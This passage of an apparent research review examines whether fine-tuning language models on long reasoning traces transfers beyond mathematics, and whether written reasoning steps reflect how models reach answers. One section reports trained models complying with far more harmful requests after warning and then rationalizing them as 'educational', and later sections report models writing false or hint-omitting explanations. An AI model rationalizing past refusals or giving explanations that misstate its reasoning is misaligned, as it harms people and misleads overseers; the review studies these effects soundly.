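In the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the training text. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own attempts, so reinforcement learning, which trains on those attempts, needs to change the model less than training on text from another source does. They report that training on its own outputs is what helps a model transfer, even when the training is supervised.

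As part of their evidence, Huan and colleagues measured in the 2025 version how far each model's internal activity had moved from its starting point, along the two directions in which it varied most. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after training on long traces. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the reinforcement learning model had gained 7.5 points on those tasks and the long-trace model had lost 24.6. The model trained on short answers shifted by 113.7 and lost only 16.7 points. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' token probabilities less, which fits their explanation better.

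### Scores that fall before they rise

Ren and colleagues argued in April 2026 that some earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They collected 20,480 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B write long traces for them, and kept one correct trace for each. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the whole set eight times. Each pass took 80 updates of the model's parameters. These scores are averages over three training runs:

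| Test | Before training | After 20 updates | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one pass, the results were much like those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a decline in instruction following. After eight passes, the model had improved on all five tests. The final scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.7 points.

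Answer length helps explain the early drop. On GPQA Diamond, answers averaged 1,000 tokens before training, 23,300 after 20 updates and 9,000 at the end. The model had learned to write long traces but not yet to finish them, so with a limit of 32,768 tokens, many of the early answers were probably cut off.

Short training probably also explains part of the damage in the 2025 experiment. When Ren and colleagues trained a model for one pass at one-fifth of the learning rate, its IFEval score fell to 40.5%, close to the 42.3% that Huan and colleagues had found. Short training does not explain the collapse on HaluEval, because the same model scored 59.8% on that test, slightly better than before training.

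Training repeatedly on a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples produced scores of 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 examples produced 48.0% and 46.8%. If repetition mainly made the model memorize its training problems, the model trained on the smaller set should have scored lower on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

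### Four training sets compared

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data, using three sets built on the same problems. The first contained the long traces. The second kept the final worked solutions but removed the exploratory part of each trace. The third used solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. People had written these solutions, often briefly and with steps missing.

The last set consisted entirely of long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one solution is 2 × 3 + 7. The traces show a lot of trying, checking and starting again, but they contain hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic.

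| Training set for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, traces removed | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

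The starting score on GPQA Diamond is 44.1% here and 41.8% in their other results, a difference of about five questions. The gain from long traces is much larger.

Removing the traces removed most of the gain on AIME and GPQA Diamond. But it also made each example much shorter, so the model trained on far less text and probably wrote shorter answers in the tests. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing how a solver checks and changes course, and how much came from more training text and longer answers. A control with blank tokens, like the one Sarwar and colleagues used, would help separate these effects.

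The NuminaMath result shows how a poor training set can make supervised fine-tuning seem not to transfer. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the solutions. However, a Qwen model wrote the better solutions and people wrote the NuminaMath ones, so the sets also differed in how closely they resembled the student model's own writing. Huan and colleagues' explanation would predict the same drop. The teacher doesn't have to be a Qwen model, since DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same problems worked about as well as Qwen3-32B's.

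Countdown provides the best evidence that something more general than mathematical content can transfer. After practising this game, which includes no competition problems, the model solved an average of 12.5 out of 30 AIME problems, up from 4.4. It also gained 9 points on graduate-level science. Countdown can't have taught it the algebra or chemistry in those tests, so the model must already have known a good deal of both. The training may have taught it to search for solutions, or only prompted it to search in a way it had already learned.

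### Weaker models that copied only the length

The same long traces helped the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, much less. After eight passes, its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond. Its answers on GPQA Diamond grew from 3,800 tokens to 28,200, close to the limit. A score of 9.4% is far below what guessing would produce, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. In one number theory problem, it found the correct candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens.

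The small model's full results are a little better than Ren and colleagues suggest. They describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test, but its score rose from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 41.8% to 59.4% on HaluEval. Even so, a researcher who trained only this model could reasonably conclude that long traces don't improve mathematics, let alone transfer to programming.

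A model's size alone doesn't predict whether it benefits. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started out much weaker at mathematics. Training on Countdown raised InternLM's MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5% and its AIME score from 1.7% to 2.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough knowledge from pretraining before it can use a general way of searching.

### The loss of safety

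Training on long traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although none of the training problems involved such requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of them. The figure was 23.3% after training on the solutions without traces and 53.7% after training on long traces.

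The traces suggest how this happens. The trained model often began with a warning, then wrote that the request could be for educational purposes, and answered it. Ren and colleagues think the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as another one. They searched for this pattern with a list of phrases and found it in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them.

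That count is weaker evidence than the rise in harmful answers. The search flagged any response with more than two phrases from the list, and a longer response has more chances to contain them. The starting models had also received only pretraining, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a model with full safety training. But a study that tested only mathematics, science and programming would have missed the problem.

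### Matching the number of attempts

Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is difficult because they use data differently. In a 2026 comparison, Ren and colleagues gave both the same problems and the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning reached 66.0% on AIME, and the better of two reinforcement learning runs reached 19.7%. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, on a different set of problems, so Ren and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs were probably a weak baseline. Ren and colleagues say their comparison doesn't show a general advantage for supervised fine-tuning.

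Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, focused on the amount of training data. In their reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B made eight attempts at each of about 17,400 mathematics problems. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem uses about an eighth as many examples, so the researchers built larger supervised sets, the largest of which matched the roughly 138,000 attempts used in reinforcement learning. The solutions in some sets came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and those in others came from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning.

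| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average on 12 tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8% |
| One solution per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9% |
| One solution per problem, from the reinforcement-trained copy | 38.7% |
| Matched attempts, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7% |
| Matched attempts, from the reinforcement-trained copy | 43.7% |
| Matched attempts, 90% from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4% |

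Hou and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can generalize even better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence supports a tie. The best mixture led by 0.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points before allowing for differences between training runs, which they did not measure. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting model, the lead was 0.1 points.

The source of the data matters even more for the conclusion, because the supervised model caught up only when most of its examples came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can pass on what reinforcement learning produced, including its benefits outside mathematics, but not that it could have produced the same skill alone. With the same number of examples from Qwen3-14B, the supervised model was still 7 points behind.

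Unreadable answers may also account for much of the gap. The model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a modified version of it. Guessing would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. These two tests account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which the model trailed reinforcement learning. On the other ten tests, the order is the same but the differences are much smaller: the averages were 37.5% before training, 41.7% with solutions from Qwen3-14B, 43.2% with solutions from the reinforcement-trained copy, and 44.7% with reinforcement learning.

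More data helped even though 98,641 of the 138,264 attempts ended in a wrong answer. Two models rated most of the intermediate steps in a sample of these attempts as correct. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong attempts with correct ones, the average stayed about the same, at 43.4%.

The gain did not come just from training for longer. Three passes through the 39,623 correct attempts used almost as much computation as one pass through the full set, but the model did worse outside mathematics. This does not necessarily conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps, because the full set also repeated problems, with up to eight varied attempts at each. Both results would make sense if repeating a problem helps and varying the solutions helps more, but neither study tested this directly.

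Hou and colleagues think that varied solutions help because they include rarer methods. They had a model label the methods in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods in total. When they left out solutions that used the rarer methods, the trained model used those methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550, and in 40 correct answers instead of 108. This shows that the training examples affect which methods a model uses. It is weaker evidence that the rare methods caused the higher scores, because Hou and colleagues report how often the models used them but not overall accuracy.

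They also prove a version of this idea for a very simple model with one attention layer, trained with a single update. Each question has *K* methods that lead to a correct answer. After supervised fine-tuning, a method that makes up at least 1/log *K* of the examples also works on new kinds of questions. If a method makes up no more than 1/*K* of them, the model answers correctly with probability at most one half. Reinforcement learning handles all *K* methods well. The result depends heavily on the setup, because the proof assumes that one method per question dominates the supervised examples, while the reward treats all correct methods equally.

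### Counting lost and gained answers separately

An average score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers cancel out lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures forgetting question by question, as *F*, the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

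On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. With *k* options, a model that guesses gets one question right for every *k* − 1 it gets wrong, so the number of wrong answers reveals roughly how many correct ones were lucky. If *a* is accuracy, the share of questions that would seem forgotten by luck alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

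Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. By the formula, guessing would explain losses on 0.4 ÷ 3 × 0.4, or 5.3%, of the questions, so the model forgot about 6.7%. The correction doesn't cover questions that a model solves on only some attempts, so Harmon and colleagues recommend repeated runs.

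They applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of models. Training pretrained models to reason mostly brought large gains in mathematics and logic, with little forgetting. The main exceptions were general knowledge, with moderate forgetting (10% to 20% of questions), and culture, with more. One mathematics model forgot a lot in many categories, mainly because it did not follow the instructions in the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues caution that a lost answer may still be in the model but be harder to bring out.

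They grouped supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together because the two showed similar patterns of forgetting. This similarity fits poorly with a sharp divide in which one method memorizes and the other generalizes, though the study wasn't designed to compare them.

### Designing a transfer check

A transfer check should cover several subjects and report each one separately. Changing the subject of the training data is also useful. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics traces and another on programming traces. The programming model did better on LiveCodeBench (66.9% against 55.1%) and worse on AIME (60.3% against 66.0%). On GPQA Diamond, a science test that neither model had trained for, the programming model scored 62.5% and the mathematics model 63.3%. We would expect such similar gains in science if both kinds of traces strengthened a shared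 skill.

Researchers should test the model at several points in training, since a single early score can be misleading. Longer training can also lower scores. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores eventually fell across most subjects, including mathematics.

The check should also include more than one starting model. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B followed the same pattern as Qwen3-14B on science, falling from 31.6% to 9.6% on GPQA Diamond before rising to 50.2%. But its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% after eight passes, which were enough to restore Qwen3-14B's ability to follow instructions.

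The tests should cover skills the model may have lost, including following instructions, factual knowledge and refusing harmful requests, and should count questions it newly gets wrong separately from those it newly gets right. They should also count unfinished and unreadable answers, because in several of the worst failures to transfer in these studies, models scored well below chance.

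## Finding out what role the written steps play

Long traces raised scores in several of the experiments described so far, and removing them took away most of the gain. Researchers test which features of the traces matter by damaging the training traces in controlled ways and retraining the model. They test whether a trained model's answer depends on the steps it writes by altering those steps and checking whether the answer changes. The two kinds of experiment can lead to different conclusions, because a model may learn from steps that its answers don't later depend on.

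### Training on damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview reached the correct answer. They then retrained the same starting checkpoint on altered versions of the data. One version contained a similar number of traces that ended in wrong answers. In others, they replaced digits at random or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but".

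To alter the order of the reasoning, the researchers had another model split each trace wherever it changed direction. They then made three versions of the traces, one with some steps shuffled, one with some deleted, and one with some replaced by steps from other problems. They left the worked solution after each trace intact.

For the baker problem, a trace with random digits might read "4 × 6 = 71, and 71 − 38 = 2". In a shuffled trace, the step that subtracts 15 from 24 might come before the step that works out the 24. In a trace with inserted steps, a step that counts rolls might be followed by one that finds the area of a triangle.

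| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 84.8% | 16.7% | 67.5% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Correct | 89.2% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| All "wait" sentences removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
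| All digits random | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 85.6% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 49.5% |
| A third of steps replaced | 86.6% | 33.3% | 77.5% | 57.2% | 63.7% |
| All steps replaced | 77.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% before training, but their four scores average 54.2%, a figure they use elsewhere in the paper. With the corrected average, training on fully shuffled traces produced a gain of 2 points rather than a tiny loss.

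### Testing the slogan "structure, not content"

Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The shuffled traces provide good evidence that structure matters and that length and a thoughtful tone are not enough. After training on shuffled traces, the model wrote longer AIME answers than after training on correct ones (18,054 tokens on average, compared with 13,088) and used more words such as "wait". More than 92% of its responses opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. Yet it solved only 7 AIME problems, compared with 12 after training on correct traces.

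But the largest drop in the table came from changing content. With every digit random, the average fell to 2.7%, far below the result for any change to the order of steps. A simple calculation suggests why 70% did so much less harm. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the chance that the correct digit appears in a given place is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

Each wrong digit appears 7% of the time, so the correct digit is about five times as common as any other, and a model trained to predict the next token should still favour it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the traces contain no arithmetic to learn. The 70% result therefore shows that training tolerates random noise, which is a weaker claim than saying the numbers don't matter.

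The collapse may also have happened because the model was trained to give random answers. Li and colleagues say they kept the final solutions intact when they changed the order of the steps, but they don't say whether they did so when they randomized the digits.

The size of the change also matters. Shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about the same as using wrong answers or randomizing 70% of the digits. At two thirds, the difference was clearer, with average scores of 57.2% for shuffling, 53.5% for deletion and 52.0% for replacement. Replacing steps also changes the content, since a step about triangles is irrelevant to a problem about rolls. It would be more accurate to say that steps need to concern the problem and follow from one another, and that training can tolerate scattered mistakes.

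The small tests make the smaller differences hard to interpret. Training on wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME questions account for 2.5 of those. By the rule of thumb used earlier for paired comparisons, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 2.8 points. A drop of 3 or 4 points could therefore be chance, or the real loss could be about twice as large. The drops of 10 to 22 points from shuffling, deleting or replacing every step are much too large to be chance, and the two bigger tests show the same pattern.

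### Wrong answers and wrong steps

A trace with a wrong answer can contain mostly sound steps. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared such traces with correct ones from the same teacher, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and with solutions written by people. These are the results for their smallest Gemma student:

| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Countdown |
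|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 29% | none available |
| Teacher's traces, correct answers | 23% | 38% | 36% |
| Teacher's traces, wrong answers | 19% | 40% | 16% |

Models trained on traces with wrong answers scored higher on both mathematics tests than models trained on human solutions. On Countdown, the number game described in the previous section, training on correct traces more than doubled the score compared with training on wrong ones. A Countdown solution has to hit its target exactly, so a trace that misses it gives the student less to learn from. All of these scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest each model reached during training.

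Chandra and colleagues also read ten teacher traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the teacher counted the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It added up three overlapping cases with three options each and got 9, which happens to be right.

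To test thoroughly bad reasoning, the researchers had the teacher model write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with correct traces. The student model scored 23% on MATH-500 when trained with no flawed traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every trace was flawed. Before any training, the student scored 12% without worked examples in the prompt. The content of the traces therefore matters a great deal once the errors affect the whole argument.

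Other studies disagree about whether to filter out traces with wrong answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on the 2025 AIME after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces, and 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. The difference is two questions, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Filtering also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), which used reading-comprehension questions, training on only the correct traces worked better than training on the larger, full set, and training on only the incorrect ones worked worst.

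### Reinforcement learning after bad examples

Bad traces can do lasting harm or very little, depending on the training that follows. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, prepared 361 versions of the GSM8K training data for a 1-billion-parameter model. A program changed one equation in a solution and usually carried the error through to the end. Some versions paired wrong steps with the right answer or right steps with a wrong answer.

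A question counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. With supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy fell from 43.61% with clean data to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer lowered accuracy the most. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to about 60% at every level of corruption.

Misra and colleagues got better results from an even simpler starting point. They fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples, each with a nonsensical sum such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.30%, compared with 60.71% when they started from clean GSM8K solutions and 35.00% when they skipped supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that the model mainly learns the form of an answer from supervised fine-tuning and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

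That conclusion fits their set-up, but form was especially important there because the marking program accepted answers only in an exact format. With 32 attempts per question, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 80.1%, and no other starting point beat it by as much as 10 points. The short examples may mostly have made the model's answers more reliable. The reinforcement learning also used the correct answers to all the GSM8K training problems, so good information was available at that stage.

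### Wording, length and detail

Changing only the wording of correct solutions can affect test scores. Chandra and colleagues had the teacher reword the human-written MATH solutions without adding anything. Scores rose from 17% to 20% for the small Gemma student and from 30% to 37% for one with 9 billion parameters. They attribute the gains to the student giving the reworded text a higher probability, though the measured difference was slight.

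Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, kept 22,571 questions and their answers fixed and had a model rewrite the traces in three styles. They then fine-tuned two Polish models. These are the scores on a Polish reasoning test:

| Traces | Average length | PLLuM-8B | Bielik-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
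| None (starting checkpoint) | | 31.6% | 62.4% |
| Original, detailed | 2,613 tokens | 37.4% | 67.1% |
| Summarized | 399 tokens | 35.2% | 52.9% |
| Childlike | 3,729 tokens | 30.5% | 49.7% |
| Lengthy | 9,930 tokens | 30.9% | 70.1% |

The childlike traces directly test the claim that structure matters and content doesn't. They kept the original train of thought but replaced details and calculations with vague filler. Although they were longer than the detailed traces, Bielik scored 17 points lower after fine-tuning on them than on the detailed ones, and ended up below its starting checkpoint. The childlike traces were also less typical of ordinary text, which may explain some of the drop.

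Langner and colleagues hoped to use such properties to predict which dataset would work best. Scores correlated with how closely a trace matched its question in meaning for the smaller model, and with how repetitive the traces were for the larger one. But they had only four datasets per model, so several properties could correlate with the scores by chance. The table does show that the best trace length for one model can be a poor choice for another.

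### Altering the steps a model has written

None of these training experiments shows whether the finished model uses its steps. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They usually test this by changing the trace and having the model answer again. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes four common changes, shown here on the baker problem:

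| Change | Altered trace | Answer if the model relies on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The baker makes 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. | may no longer be 9 |
| Add a mistake | The baker makes 4 × 6 = 26 rolls. After the sale, 26 − 15 = 11 remain. | 11 |
| Replace it with filler | ... | may no longer be 9 |
| Reword it | Four trays of six make 24. Taking away 15 leaves 9. | 9 |

If the answer changes to 11, the model relied at least partly on the written steps. If it stays at 9 despite the mistake, the model may have noticed the error or worked out the answer without using the steps. Replacing text with filler after training differs from the blank-token control in the Structured Thoughts experiment, which put the blanks in the training data.

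Splitting a problem into subquestions can make a model rely more on its steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model related to Claude 1.3. The model either wrote ordinary steps, wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion separately without seeing the original question.

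| Measure, averaged over four tests | Ordinary steps | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the trace short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favours a wrong answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

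Answering the subquestions separately made the model rely more on its steps by every measure, but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When the subquestions were answered in one text, the model followed added mistakes far more often than with ordinary steps, but misleading prompts also affected it more. The tidy format alone did not stop the model from being influenced by something its written steps left out. These results are for prompting, so they can't show whether fine-tuning on subquestions has the same effect.

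### A test that includes a fine-tuned model

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on three models, one of them fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They chose questions that each model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer. MMLU is a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

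| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama usually recovered the correct answer on easy problems and followed the error more often on hard ones. The kind of error doesn't explain this difference, since Gemma followed wrong numbers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on harder arithmetic. But some answers on BIG-Bench Hard were marked wrong by mistake. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human raters judged that it had followed the error in 24% of cases on that test, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The order of the three tests was the same under the human ratings.

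The distilled DeepSeek model rarely followed errors. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made this model by supervised fine-tuning on the traces of R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model may have learned to check its work from those traces. However, Jia and Mu altered only the steps that the model writes after its long thinking trace. If that trace was still in the context, the model could have taken the correct result from it. The model scored only 38.5% on GSM8K in their test, while another Qwen model of the same size scored 88.4% in an experiment described earlier, so something in the procedure probably went wrong for many questions.

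Jia and Mu did not test the DeepSeek model's starting checkpoint, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A better design would make the same changes before and after training, on questions both versions can solve.

Other researchers have altered the long thinking trace itself, and their results show that reasoning models do use it, but that some steps influence them more than others. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the models were usually influenced more by an inserted step that announced a change of direction than by one that continued the argument. Inserted steps that the models followed also had more influence on the conclusion when they came early in the trace.

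### Right answers after wrong steps

A model can give a correct answer after steps that don't support it. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small models on questions about short texts. Each structured example first named the type of question, then quoted the fact needed to answer it. In another version of the examples, both steps were deliberately wrong but the final answer was right.

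| Test and model | Answer only | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

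Training on correct steps usually didn't help on these tasks. It beat training on answers alone in only two of the seven comparisons, one of them by 0.3 points, and it did worse than training on wrong steps in three.

One CoTemp question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. After training on wrong steps, the smaller Llama model quoted an irrelevant fact about a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The facts quoted in its training examples never led to the answers, so the model could lower its loss only by working out the answers from the question and the text. It learned to answer new questions, but also to write false explanations.

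Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between correct steps and correct answers, but they tested only models trained with wrong steps, and such training would encourage a model to ignore its steps. Their scoring of the steps also looks unreliable, because on MARCO the models trained to quote the wrong paragraph were scored as picking the right one more often than those trained to quote the right one. The accuracy of the final answers is more reliable evidence.

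They also asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well different kinds of traces explained the model's conclusion. The short decompositions scored 4.86 and DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored 3.31. Yet for three of the four models they compared, training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy and training on the decompositions gave the lowest. The ratings measure how clear a trace is to readers, and a clear trace does not necessarily show how the model found its answer. A clear list of subquestions in a paper's examples is therefore not evidence that decomposition caused the gain.

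### The debate over what traces reflect

Researchers still disagree about whether traces describe a model's reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science writer John Pavlus contrasts claims that this reasoning is an illusion with reasoning models' success on olympiad problems and an open research problem. Those successes are limited evidence about the traces, because checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether the trace before it describes how the model found it.

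Kambhampati's group argues that people should stop calling these tokens reasoning traces. They cite the question-answering results and *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which models learned to solve mazes from the step-by-step records of a search program. According to Bhambri and colleagues, those models stayed accurate even when the researchers swapped the records between problems. Models trained from scratch on mazes may behave differently from large pretrained ones, but the result shows that a trace can help in training even when its meaning is irrelevant.

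*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a common test counts too many traces as unfaithful. Researchers add a hint to the question and count the trace as unfaithful if the model follows the hint but the trace doesn't mention it. The paper proposes also replacing the trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to the original answer even though it left out the hint.

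Jia and Mu's results on hard problems also support the view that traces matter. They show that written steps can determine what comes next, but not whether those steps describe the calculation inside the model. Jia and Mu could predict from the model's internal activity whether it would follow an error, with 86.2% accuracy. Altering that activity changed the outcome in at most 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also combines altered steps with measurements of internal activity, because a changed answer alone doesn't show how a step had its effect.

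Much of the disagreement comes from judging traces by different standards. A trace can omit something that influenced the answer and still be necessary for reaching it, and a model can depend on its trace for a hard problem but not for an easy one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, accepts that traces can mislead but suggests making them more faithful. A trainer could change whichever factor the model described as decisive in its trace, then reward the model if its answer changes as the trace implied.

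An unfaithful trace is no reason to dismiss a higher test score, because a model can solve new problems by a method it doesn't write down. Faithfulness matters when researchers claim that the written steps produced the answers, or when people plan to rely on the trace as an explanation.

### Traces that disappear in later training

A model may stop writing thinking traces after further fine-tuning, even if writing them was useful. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate thinking trace. They counted how often each model wrote a complete thinking trace that a program could separate from the answer.

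On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B entirely stopped writing the separate traces that their developers had trained them to produce, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Someone looking only at the scores would have seen a successful adaptation. The models could still write explanations as part of their answers, so they may have kept working in steps.

The loss also affected mathematics. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B with its default format wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K questions, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Accuracy was 98% for responses with a valid trace. This suggests the model could still reason well when it wrote a trace, though it may have written traces mainly for the easier questions.

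Training programs can represent a missing trace as an empty thinking block or leave the block out, and this choice made a large difference to how often models kept their traces. On chemistry questions, Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces in 71% of its responses with the empty block and in none without it. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept more of its traces without the block. Twist and colleagues found that the default format was not reliably safer.

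Setting the loss on the empty block to zero reduced the damage, because the model was no longer trained to leave the block empty. For Qwen3-8B, this preserved most of the traces on mathematics and programming, though its best chemistry score was only 44% to 47%. Adding traces from a teacher model worked well for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B but badly for Olmo-3-7B, which then wrote valid traces for only 22% of GSM8K questions. Each test used 256 questions and the results are averages of two training runs, so small differences between the remedies may be due to chance, but the complete loss of traces in two models is far too large to be explained that way.

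## Telling a new ability from one the model already had

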